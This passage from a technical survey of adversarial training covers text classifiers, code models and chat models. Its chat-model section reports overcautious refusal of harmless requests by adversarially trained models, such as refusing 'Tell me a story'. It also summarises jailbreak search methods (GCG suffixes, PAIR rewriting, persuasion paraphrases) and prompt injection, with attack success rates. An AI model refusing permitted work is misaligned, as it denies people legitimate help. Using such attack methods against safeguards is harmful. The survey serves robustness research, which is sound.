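| 2 (now b) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Changing the first letter to b should raise the loss by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and changing it to c should lower it by 0.3. Changing the second letter should raise the loss by 0.6 if the new letter is a, and by 0.1 if it is c. HotFlip therefore changes the second letter to a. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps, and HotFlip can rank them all using one gradient.

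Like FGSM, this estimate treats the loss as linear, so the true change in loss can be far from the estimate or have the opposite sign. HotFlip can limit these errors by recomputing the gradient after each swap and using beam search to keep the best few sequences of swaps. Finding a sequence of r swaps with a beam of width b takes about b × r gradients. In the example, computing the exact loss of every candidate would take b × r × 13,800 evaluations.

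Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They allowed a swap only if it didn't produce another word in the vocabulary, which makes a change of meaning less likely. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved an article from world news to science and technology. With a beam of width ten, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic.

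For training they used a weaker search. They computed one gradient per text and made all the top-ranked swaps at once, in 20% of the characters. This would be the best choice if the loss really were linear. They compared it with two other kinds of training and tested every network with beam search:

| Training | Error on unaltered texts | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
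| Random character changes tried on the model | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to embeddings along the gradient | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real swaps gave the most robust network and the lowest error on unaltered texts, whereas adversarial training usually raises error on unaltered images. But the attack still succeeded 69% of the time, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to the difference between the quick search used in training and the beam search used in the test. *White-to-Black* (2019) adds that HotFlip does not use the results of attacking one text when it attacks the next, and trains a separate model on HotFlip's output.

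Attacks that replace whole words have fewer usable changes, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

### When greedy search comes close to the maximum

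Lei and colleagues give a condition under which greedy search over words has a guarantee. Let f(S) be the highest score for a chosen wrong label that the adversary can reach by replacing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a word to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first:

f(S + word) − f(S) ≥ f(T + word) − f(T) whenever T contains S

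Suppose the best set of m words would raise the score by G. With diminishing returns, the separate gains of these m words add up to at least G, so at least one word gains G/m or more on its own. The same argument applies to whatever part of G is still missing after each step. Greedy search therefore closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap each time, and after m steps the gap is at most

G × (1 − 1/m)ᵐ < G/e

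So greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible rise in the score. If the adversary may replace only two words, it achieves at least 75%.

Lei and colleagues claim that f is submodular for two kinds of network. One is a convolutional network that applies filters to windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and no allowed replacement can lower a filter's response. The network must also have no dropout (randomly switching off units) and no softmax (turning scores into probabilities).

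As stated, this claim is wrong. Suppose a single filter reads words in pairs, and its response is 0 to the first pair and 1.5 to the second. Replacing either word of the first pair adds 1 to that pair's response. The network keeps only the highest response, so replacing one word leaves the score at 1.5, but replacing both raises it to 2. The second replacement adds 0.5 after the first but nothing on its own, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The claim holds if each window contains only one word and each word has only one possible replacement.

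The other kind is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates its hidden state after each one. Here the hidden state must be a single number, its weight and the output weight must be positive, and the activation function must be concave and never decrease. The result is sound, but it covers only a narrow class of networks. The recurrent network in Lei and colleagues' experiments has 512 hidden units. ReLU isn't concave, and the S-shaped functions common in recurrent networks are concave only for positive inputs.

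Even where the guarantee holds, 63% of the maximum may not be enough for training. In the two-edit example, an edit that reached 82% of the maximum loss gave a gradient with the wrong sign.

Lei and colleagues also compared three searches on a convolutional classifier, using the same synonym lists and replacing up to 20% of the words. Their own search picks the five words with the largest gradients, tries combinations of replacements for them and keeps the best.

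| Search | News | Emails | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate only | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks five words, then trial of combinations | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. On news articles, the combined search took about a fifth as long as the greedy search. The comparison is somewhat unfair to greedy search because the classifier used dropout during the test, whose randomness can hide the small gain from a single replacement. Still, the comparison suggests using the gradient to decide where to look and the actual score to decide what to change.

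Retraining a recurrent network once on attacked versions of 20% of its training documents raised its accuracy on attacked reviews from 30.0% to 46.7%. The experiment used a broader attack that also paraphrases whole sentences.

### Searching among embeddings

The alternative is to apply PGD to the embeddings, as if they were pixels. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, train language models as follows:

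1. Look up the embeddings of a text and add a small random perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both δ and the parameters θ.
3. Take a PGD step on δ within a ball of radius ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times.
4. Update θ once, using the average of the K parameter gradients.

Free training on images updates θ after every step, so each δ is slightly out of date. FreeLB keeps θ fixed during the search and takes about as much compute as training with K-step PGD.

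Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to protect against attacks. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, it raised the language model BERT-base's average score from 78.3 to 79.4 and the larger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

They describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no text edit can. This is true only if the ball around each word's embedding contains the embeddings of all its allowed replacements, and a small ball may contain no other word's embedding.

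### The convex hull of synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, fit the region to the synonyms instead. They let the adversary use any weighted average of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ, with no weight below 0 and all weights adding up to 1

The set of these averages is the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three synonyms in a plane, it is a triangle with a synonym at each corner. A ball may leave out some synonyms or include a lot of irrelevant space. An axis-aligned box includes every synonym, but in hundreds of dimensions most of it is far from any of them.

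This relaxation makes the search manageable. An average film review in Dong and colleagues' data has 6¹⁰⁸ versions, but one backward pass gives the slope for every weight of every word, and the search takes ten gradient steps. Because the hulls contain all the real versions, the highest loss over the hulls is at least as high as the highest loss over the real versions, though the search may not find that maximum.

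The worst point in the hull may also match no real sentence. A loss that is linear in each embedding has a maximum at a corner, where there is a real word, but a nonlinear loss may peak between words. Suppose two synonyms have the embeddings 0 and 1, and the loss at v is 1 − 4(v − 0.5)². Both words give a loss of 0, while the point halfway between them gives a loss of 1. Training on that point would target an error that no text can cause, and rounding the attack to either word would bring the loss back to 0.

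Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the adversary's objective, proportional to the entropy of the weights:

entropy = −(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + … + wₜ log wₜ)

The entropy is 0 when one synonym has all the weight and 0.69 when two synonyms have equal weights. The penalty pushes the search towards real words without forcing it to choose one. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 61.6% to about 76% under one attack and from 75.1% to 78.2% under the other. A larger penalty improved the first result but worsened the second. Dong and colleagues explain that too strong a penalty keeps the search from finding hard enough examples.

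The experiments compared several training methods on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Both test attacks replace words with synonyms. The genetic attack evolves a population of candidate texts, while PWWS ranks the words by importance and replaces them greedily.

| Training | Recurrent: genetic | Recurrent: PWWS | Convolutional: genetic | Convolutional: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
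| Ball around each embedding | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box around the synonyms | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Real swaps, first-order estimate | 72.5% | 66.7% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
| Convex hull with entropy penalty | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

Real swaps did much better than the ball, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, but the convex hull did better than either. So the shape of the continuous region matters at least as much as whether the search is continuous or discrete. The box also supports certificates.

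The hull's advantage may not come entirely from a better search. When training uses a weighted average, the gradient can update the embeddings of all synonyms with non-zero weights together. Dong and colleagues copied the resulting embeddings into a new recurrent network, kept them fixed and trained the rest in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for a network with standard embeddings, so most of the robustness apparently came from the embeddings. After full training on the hull, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 82.5%, about six points below that of an ordinary network.

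### Real swaps compared with embedding noise

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tested how much a better discrete search helps. They also compared offline training, which generates adversarial examples once against a finished model and then retrains, with online training, which generates new ones at every training step.

The adversary may replace up to 10% of the words in a text with synonyms. Filters reject a synonym if it changes the part of speech, makes the text much less likely according to a language model, or changes the meaning too much. Even so, an average IMDB review has about 10⁶⁴ possible versions.

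They search these versions with best-first search, which keeps every candidate it has scored in a queue and returns to an earlier one if the current sequence of swaps stops improving. In their illustration, the best first swap lowers the correct label's probability to 0.60 but leads to no error. The second-best lowers it only to 0.65, but another swap then brings it down to 0.40. Greedy search misses this second path because it keeps only the best first swap. To save time, the search first masks each word to find the position that matters most, then tries synonyms only there. For a typical IMDB review with 97 replaceable words and 3.6 synonyms for each, this takes about 101 evaluations per step instead of 350.

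In the table below, a review or question counts towards robust accuracy only if the model answers correctly and neither best-first search nor TextFooler, an earlier attack, finds an error within 2,000 evaluations. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages from Wikipedia.

| Training | IMDB robust accuracy | IMDB training time | BoolQ robust accuracy | BoolQ training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
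| Ordinary | 41.2% | ×1 | 50.0% | ×1 |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | ×1.8 | 55.8% | ×3.9 |
| Twelve random versions of each text | 60.1% | ×11.5 | 63.0% | ×13.2 |
| Best-first search, offline | 54.3% | ×60.0 | 62.3% | ×63.2 |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, online | 68.5% | ×249.3 | 66.0% | ×280.4 |
| Best-first search, online | 78.9% | ×270.7 | 68.7% | ×215.9 |

Online search gave by far the most robust model on IMDB, and accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly on both tasks. The model was also more robust to a genetic attack, a search that training had not used. Under this attack, accuracy on IMDB was 81.9% after online training and 54.1% after ordinary training.

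Searching well for hard examples helps little if training then changes the model so that they are no longer hard. Adding twelve random versions of each text beat offline best-first search on both tasks and took about a fifth of the time. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, random examples scored 46 points below the convex hull method on IMDB. Their adversary could choose from a much larger set of versions, and a random version from a larger set is less likely to be hard.

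Ivgi and Berant's conclusion that discrete search dramatically outperforms FreeLB holds for online search, but not always for offline search. On IMDB, FreeLB beat every offline method and less than doubled the training time. On BoolQ, it did worse than even random sampling. The methods differed little on SST-2, whose short film-review sentences have only about 28 versions each. Online best-first search reached 85.3%, FreeLB 82.1% and ordinary training 80.5%.

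### Language models that answer requests

Adversarial training of a large language model usually aims to prevent harmful answers rather than wrong labels. The adversary searches for a rewording of a harmful request, or a string of tokens to append to it, that makes the model comply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes.

The adversary maximises the probability of a particular harmful reply. Training then lowers the probability of that reply to the altered request and raises the probability of a refusal. A third term in the training loss rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything. The adversary and the training step have different objectives, as in Robey and colleagues' non-zero-sum game.

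R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on suffixes made of real tokens. It finds them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then computes the exact loss for many of them. Generating one adversarial example takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request. Each embedding may move by 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs ten forward and ten backward passes per example, about 128 times fewer than R2D2. For a variant called CAPO, they report 299 times fewer passes over the whole of training. The reduction in machine time seems to be smaller. *MixAT* (2025) lists 128 GPU-hours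 for R2D2 on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, and about 13 for CAT.

Training on embeddings protected models against attacks in real text. CAT made all five models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested more robust on average to three text attacks. CAPO made the small model Phi-3 resist every attempt in their main tests. Fine-tuning without any perturbation brought no gain, so the inner search was necessary. However, a single gradient step worked about as well as ten. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value is what four data points would produce, so this is weak evidence for using one loss as a substitute for the other.

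It is less clear which method is more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* tested the published versions of both models and found the reverse order, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Each test used 40 requests from the same collection, so the result probably depends heavily on how the attack is run.

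Both methods made models less useful in a way that standard tests can miss. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as bluntly as the harmful ones in its training data. Multiple-choice tests rarely reveal this, because they usually leave out the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking.

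### Perturbing embeddings around a paraphrase

*MixAT* combines the two kinds of search. It rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request. The allowed set is a collection of small balls, each centred on a real text, rather than one ball around the original. By default, half of the training batches use rewritten requests and the rest use the originals.

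The next table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The costs are estimates for Zephyr.

| Training | Zephyr: attack succeeded | Zephyr: harmless answered | Cost | Llama 3 8B: attack succeeded | Llama 3 8B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.0% | 98.8% | – | 90.0% | 98.0% |
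| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 | – | – |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Embeddings around paraphrases (MixAT) | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with 10% GCG samples | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Models trained on only one kind of change remained vulnerable to others. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded against CAT on 55% of the requests, and GCG succeeded on 55% against training with paraphrases. Alternating between paraphrases and embedding perturbations, without combining them in one example, reduced the share of requests on which attacks succeeded to 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Combining them reduced it further. However, the test used only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The paper's text also gives 12.5% for the main Zephyr result, while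 its table gives 15.0%.

MixAT training made Llama 3 much less useful. The model refused more than half of the harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones on the surface. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 73.3 to 55.6, although its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 60.8 to 59.1. The larger model Qwen2.5-32B also became less useful, answering just 47.2% of the harmless requests, down from 98.8%, though attacks succeeded on only 7.5% of the harmful ones.

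As with synonym swaps, adversarial examples help much less if they are not renewed during training. Generating them all against the original model raised the attack success rate from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

### Continuous training in 2026

Researchers still use continuous perturbations mainly because discrete search takes so much computation. Some now also perturb the model's intermediate layers, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) continues this work.

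Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to explain why training on perturbed embeddings protects against changes to text. They study linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model, on the task of inferring a linear rule from examples in the input. They prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations in training grows. But the inputs in their theory are vectors of real numbers, so the theorem does not cover the step from continuous embeddings to discrete tokens.

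The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks inputs in different directions. The bound is most favourable when these values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their variance, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six language models under six attacks.

Continuous training has done worse against prompt injection than the simpler method of training on a fixed set of attack texts. In a prompt injection attack, a document or web page that the model is processing contains instructions meant to take control of the model. *SecPO* (2026) tried six versions of continuous training on Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the simpler method.

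A longer search made the model more robust but much less accurate on ordinary tasks. In one version, going from five to ten steps reduced the attack's success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and from 83.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics problems. *SecPO* uses discrete attacks in its remaining experiments, partly because a real attacker can supply only text. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of attack, but it shows that the loss in usefulness from a low-compute inner search can outweigh the computation it saves.

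A better search would not fix every weakness. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models may refuse a request with an elaborate suffix but comply when the same request is in the past tense. They distinguish two errors. The search may miss the worst change near a training example, or the training examples may leave out whole ways of phrasing a request. Adding gradient steps to the search addresses only the first error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training.

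To cover more phrasings, Hu and colleagues fix a harmful reply and use a diffusion model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate 1,000 requests that might lead to it. They keep the 16 most effective requests for each of 100 harmful behaviours and apply continuous training to those. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the error from using generated requests is at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generator is from real language. The proof requires a bounded loss, but the logarithms in their training objective are unbounded unless they are capped.

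### From word swaps to program edits

A word swap is a convenient edit because it usually leaves every other word in place and most other swaps still possible. Filling a hole in a program sketch with a name is similar, so first-order estimates and weighted averages of embeddings can both apply to names. But a new name changes every occurrence of the variable at once, and it must not clash with a name already in use. Ivgi and Berant also note that gradient methods work less well when a word and its replacement have different numbers of tokens, as old and new names may.

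Structural edits, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, add, remove and move tokens. Unlike with word swaps, there is therefore no natural way to take a weighted average of the two versions position by position. HotFlip has a mild form of this problem when it inserts a character. It treats the insertion as a swap at that position and at every later position in the word, which is slow enough that Ebrahimi and colleagues left insertions out of training.

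Program edits can also make other edits possible, which breaks the condition for the greedy guarantee. In the earlier example with invented losses, unrolling a loop gained nothing until another edit had converted it to a `while` loop. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which training on short suffixes protected language models against much longer ones. Relying on short sequences in training is risky for program edits because edits that enable others can let a longer sequence reach structures that no shorter one produces, whereas a longer suffix only adds more tokens of the same kind.

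Program edits can keep the correct answer unchanged more reliably than text edits. A correctly implemented program edit preserves behaviour in every program to which it applies, whereas a synonym that fits one sentence may be wrong in another, and no filter catches every case. When Ivgi and Berant asked graduate students to answer BoolQ questions, accuracy was 89.0% with the original passages and 83.5% with passages altered by best-first search.

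## Training experiments on source code

For programs, the inner maximisation has two parts, choosing structural edits and choosing names, and gradients can guide only the choice of names. The experiments on source code differ mainly in how much of each part they search and how much they choose at random.

### The k-adversary's search

Ramakrishnan and colleagues approximate the k-adversary's worst choice for a program in four steps:

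1. Apply every sequence of k edits and leave the holes open, which gives a list of program sketches.
2. Put a placeholder in each hole and compute the slope of the loss for every name that could replace it.
3. Fill each hole with the name that has the largest slope.
4. Compute the loss of each finished program and keep the program with the highest loss.

The second step treats each name as a one-hot vector, as HotFlip does with characters. A variable's name has to change everywhere at once, so its slope is the sum of the slopes at all its occurrences. Suppose an edit renames `total` in the `sum` method, where it occurs three times, and the vocabulary offers three new names with these invented slopes:

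| New name | At the declaration | At the addition | At the return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| `url` | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| `sort` | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

As with HotFlip, one backward pass ranks the whole vocabulary for every hole in a sketch. The search picks `sort` over `url`, which looks best at the declaration alone but should lower the loss at the other two places.

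The search chooses names by a linear estimate and then compares the finished programs by their true losses, so the worst name may be left out of the final comparison. If a sketch has several holes, the third step also chooses each name as if the other holes still contained placeholders.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues make this search practical during training by generating the sketches in advance and setting k = 1, so each program has at most eight sketches. Training with k = 1 targets only an adversary who applies a single edit. Experiments have to test whether it also helps against longer sequences of edits.

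### Results with one edit and with five

The experiments cover the eight edits listed earlier and four data sets of Java and Python code. They use two models that predict method names, the token-based seq2seq and the path-based code2seq.

The F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct names. Precision is the share of the predicted words that belong to the true name, and recall is the share of the true name's words that the model predicts:

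F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model predicts `index` for `indexOfTarget`, its precision is 1 and its recall is ⅓, so its F1 score is 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

On one Java data set, the F1 score under attack was 23.3 after ordinary training and 32.0 after adversarial training. On another, under an attack with sequences of five edits, it was 9.8 after ordinary training and 29.7 after adversarial training. Training on single edits therefore greatly improved the score against the longer sequences tested. The five-edit attack tried only ten random sequences per program, so both of its scores are upper estimates, and a fuller search might lower them by different amounts. The gains for code2seq were smaller.

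These gains could come just from training on edited programs, or the model may need to see the most damaging edits. To separate the two explanations, Ramakrishnan and colleagues include a baseline that still edits the programs but fills the holes at random, without maximising over names. Only an improvement over this baseline is evidence that the maximisation helps.

Random names can have almost no effect on a model's predictions. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked a seq2seq model on 2,800 Python functions whose names it had predicted perfectly. When they chose both the place to edit and the new name at random, 0.00% of the words in the predictions changed. When they still chose the place at random but chose the name by gradient, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues do, 19.87% changed. Training on random names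 would rarely include an edit that makes the model fail, although random names may still raise its loss a little.

### Gradient steps on a single name

Other models are less resistant to random names. Yefet and colleagues took Java methods that code2vec had named correctly and tried a few random new names for one variable in each. This changed the prediction for 66% of the methods, while a gradient search with the same number of tries changed it for 94%.

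Their search, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), represents the variable's name as a one-hot vector v and takes a gradient step:

new v = v + η × (gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to v)

The resulting vector is no longer one-hot, so DAMP picks the name with the largest entry, renames the variable and checks the prediction. The original name's entry starts at 1 and all others at 0, so η must be large enough for another entry to exceed it. If the prediction hasn't changed, DAMP takes another step from the new name. For code2vec, it tries the two best names at each of two steps. To produce a particular wrong label, such as `contains` for the sorting method, it lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

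DAMP searches only over variable names. It either renames one existing variable or chooses a name for one unused variable, which it always declares at the end of the method.

For adversarial training, Yefet and colleagues summed two losses for each method, one on the original and one on a version produced by a single step of the search. Training took about three times as long as usual. They also fine-tuned a trained model for one pass on adversarial versions only, and trained a model that takes no variable names as input. The robustness columns show how often a correct prediction stayed correct under attack.

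| Training | F1 without attack | Robustness to renaming | Robustness to an unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Adversarial | 95.0 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary, then adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Without variable names | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary model scores 100 because the test contains only methods that it named correctly, which puts every other model at a disadvantage. This disadvantage seems small, since a model that Yefet and colleagues retrained in the ordinary way with a vocabulary of 100,000 names scored 99.0. Adversarial training therefore probably caused most of the five-point drop.

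Fine-tuning did worse on every measure, which surprised Yefet and colleagues. The fine-tuned model may have lost accuracy because it saw no original methods during the final pass. The model without names is perfectly robust to these attacks because they change nothing it reads, but it loses the information that names carry.

A filter in front of the ordinary model did slightly better against renaming than adversarial training. It replaces the variable name that fits its surroundings least with an "unknown" symbol, and it reached 74.4% robustness with an F1 score of 97.9. However, the comparison favours the filter because the adversary in this test had no access to it.

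### Choosing the place as well as the name

Ramakrishnan and colleagues let chance decide where each edit goes. Srikant and colleagues search for the place too. They illustrate the problem with a very short Python function:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The program has five sites, or places where an edit can go: two variables to rename and three positions for a print statement. Renaming `b` to `world` and printing "set" after the last line makes the model predict the name `delete`. Even in this program, an adversary who may edit two sites has 10 pairs to choose from, and with 10,000 possible names for each site, there are a billion candidates.

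The search gives each site i a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if the adversary edits the site and 0 if not, and a one-hot vector uᵢ for the new name. If Pᵢ is the vector for the current token, the model receives

(1 − zᵢ)Pᵢ + zᵢuᵢ

Srikant and colleagues relax this problem so that PGD can search it. Each switch can take any value from 0 to 1, each uᵢ can be a weighted mixture of names, and the switches must add up to at most k. They then treat the final values as probabilities and sample a real program from them. Their k limits the number of edited sites, not the number of steps in an ordered sequence.

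The place and the name affect each other's gradients. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what the model receives at site i, then

slope for the switch = gᵢ · (uᵢ − Pᵢ)

gradient for the name = zᵢgᵢ

When a switch is at 0, the gradient for the name at that site is also 0, so the search gets no information about which name would work there. A badly chosen name can also make a promising site look useless. Srikant and colleagues report that updating the switches and names together tends to get stuck. They instead alternate between improving the switches with the names fixed and improving the names with the switches fixed.

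They also found the loss too jagged for gradients to be reliable, so they smoothed it by averaging over ten random points very close to the current one. The table shows the share of correctly predicted words that each attack changed.

| Search | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random site, name by gradient | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Site and name together | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Site and name in alternation | 23.16% | 43.53% |
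| Alternation with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

Smoothing contributed more than the choice of site, which Srikant and colleagues emphasise. With one site, alternating between choosing the site by gradient and choosing the name added 3.3 points, and smoothing then added 7.1. With five sites, the two changes added 6.0 and 8.2 points respectively.

They then used two of these searches as the inner maximisation in adversarial training, with one edited site. Lower numbers mean a more robust model.

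| Search used in training | Attack: random site | Attack: alternation | Attack: alternation with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Random site, name by gradient | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Alternation with smoothing | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

This is the most direct evidence that a better search over program edits makes the trained model more robust. Both searches could use the same kinds of edit. Training with the weaker search cut the strongest attack's success rate by 11.1 points, and training with the stronger search cut it by a further 5.4. Training with the stronger search also protected better against the random-site attack than training on that attack did.

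The evidence is limited to one type of model and to three attacks that closely resemble the searches used in training. None of the attacks changes a loop or a condition.

### Random sampling, abstention and pruning

Adversarial training helped much less with type inference. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained models to predict the type, such as number or string, of each expression in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. In one of their examples, renaming a parameter from `hex` to `color` makes the model predict the wrong type for it.

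The edits in their allowed set only have to leave the correct label unchanged, so some of them change the program's behaviour. For example, replacing 2 with 7 changes what a program computes, but the correct type stays the same because both are numbers. Other edits add function parameters, wrap expressions in conditions or insert dead code.

Bielik and Vechev's inner search samples edits at random, although they call it greedy. For each example, it draws a rate, then edits each position in the program with that probability. Where several edits are possible, it picks one at random. The loss doesn't guide any of these choices. The search explores 20 modifications of each example per pass through the data during training, and 1,300 during testing.

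The difference matters when damaging edits are rare. If 0.2% of the edited versions of a program cause an error, 20 random draws have a 4% chance of including such a version, and 1,300 draws have a 93% chance. Training would then miss most of the errors that the test finds.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
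| LSTM (recurrent) | 88.2% | 87.5% | 44.9% | 51.9% |
| DeepTyper (recurrent) | 88.4% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 55.1% |
| GCN (graph) | 82.6% | 81.9% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| GNT (graph) | 89.3% | 88.3% | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| GGNN (graph) | 86.7% | 86.1% | 52.1% | 57.9% |

The gains range from 0.2 to 7 points. For DeepTyper and GCN, they are similar to or smaller than the variation between training runs. Bielik and Vechev conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough for code. They attribute this to the models reading the whole program, which means an edit anywhere can affect every prediction. The unguided search is another possible reason, and their experiments don't separate the two.

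They add two remedies. The first lets the model abstain. It gets an extra label for this, and the loss becomes

L = −log(o × p(correct label) + p(abstain))

With o = 1, a model can bring its loss to 0 by always abstaining. Training therefore starts with a large o, which rewards correct answers, then gradually lowers it.

The second remedy prunes the input. The models represent a program as a graph, and the gradient shows which nodes matter for a prediction. An optimiser then removes as many kinds of connection as it can while keeping a path from every important node to the place where the model makes the prediction. To predict the type that a call to `parseInt` returns, for example, the model may need only the function's name and the fact that the call has two arguments. Edits elsewhere can no longer affect the prediction, so the adversary has fewer useful edits to search through.

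Bielik and Vechev train several such models in sequence. Each one labels the expressions it is sure about, and the next works on the rest with those labels filled in. With a final model that must label every expression it is given, GGNN reached 67.0% robustness and 87.7% accuracy. Together, the two remedies raised robustness by about nine points on top of the 5.8-point gain from adversarial training alone.

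When the models could abstain, GNT reached 99.98% robustness, but it abstained on about 70% of the examples. This robustness score counts an abstention as a success, so a model that never answered would score 100%. A stricter measure is the share of examples that the model answers correctly both before and after every edit tried. GNT answered 29.3% of the unaltered examples correctly, and 90% of those answers stayed correct, so its score on the stricter measure is about 26%.

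### Data augmentation and maximisation

Papers on code also use the term "adversarial training" for methods that do not solve the min-max problem. Plain data augmentation adds randomly edited programs to the training set, which lowers the average loss over edits instead of the highest:

min over θ of E[ average over q in Qᵏ of L(θ, q(x), y) ]

Suppose a program has 100 edited versions, of which 99 have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3. Augmentation minimises the average loss, which is 0.129, so it puts little weight on the one bad case. Adversarial training would train only on that case, because it minimises the maximum loss, which is 3.

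The offline training that Ivgi and Berant tested on text falls between these two. It searches for damaging changes only once, against a model that is already trained.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, use this method. Their models read a C or C++ program and tell which of 104 programming exercises it solves. The attack, called Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, only renames variables and functions, and it needs no gradients. At each step it picks an existing name and a replacement at random, and accepts the change with probability

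min(1, (1 − new p) / (1 − old p))

where p is the model's probability for the correct label. If the new name lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 2 and the search always accepts the change. If the new name raises p to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5, so the search accepts it half the time. By sometimes accepting a worse name, it can get away from a set of names that no single renaming improves.

In one program, the attack renamed `sushu`, the Chinese word for "prime number" written in Latin letters, to `maxindex`, and the model then predicted a different exercise. The model had learned to rely on names like `sushu` because they reveal the exercise.

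Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial examples and added them to 38,924 training programs. They retrained each model from scratch and attacked it again.

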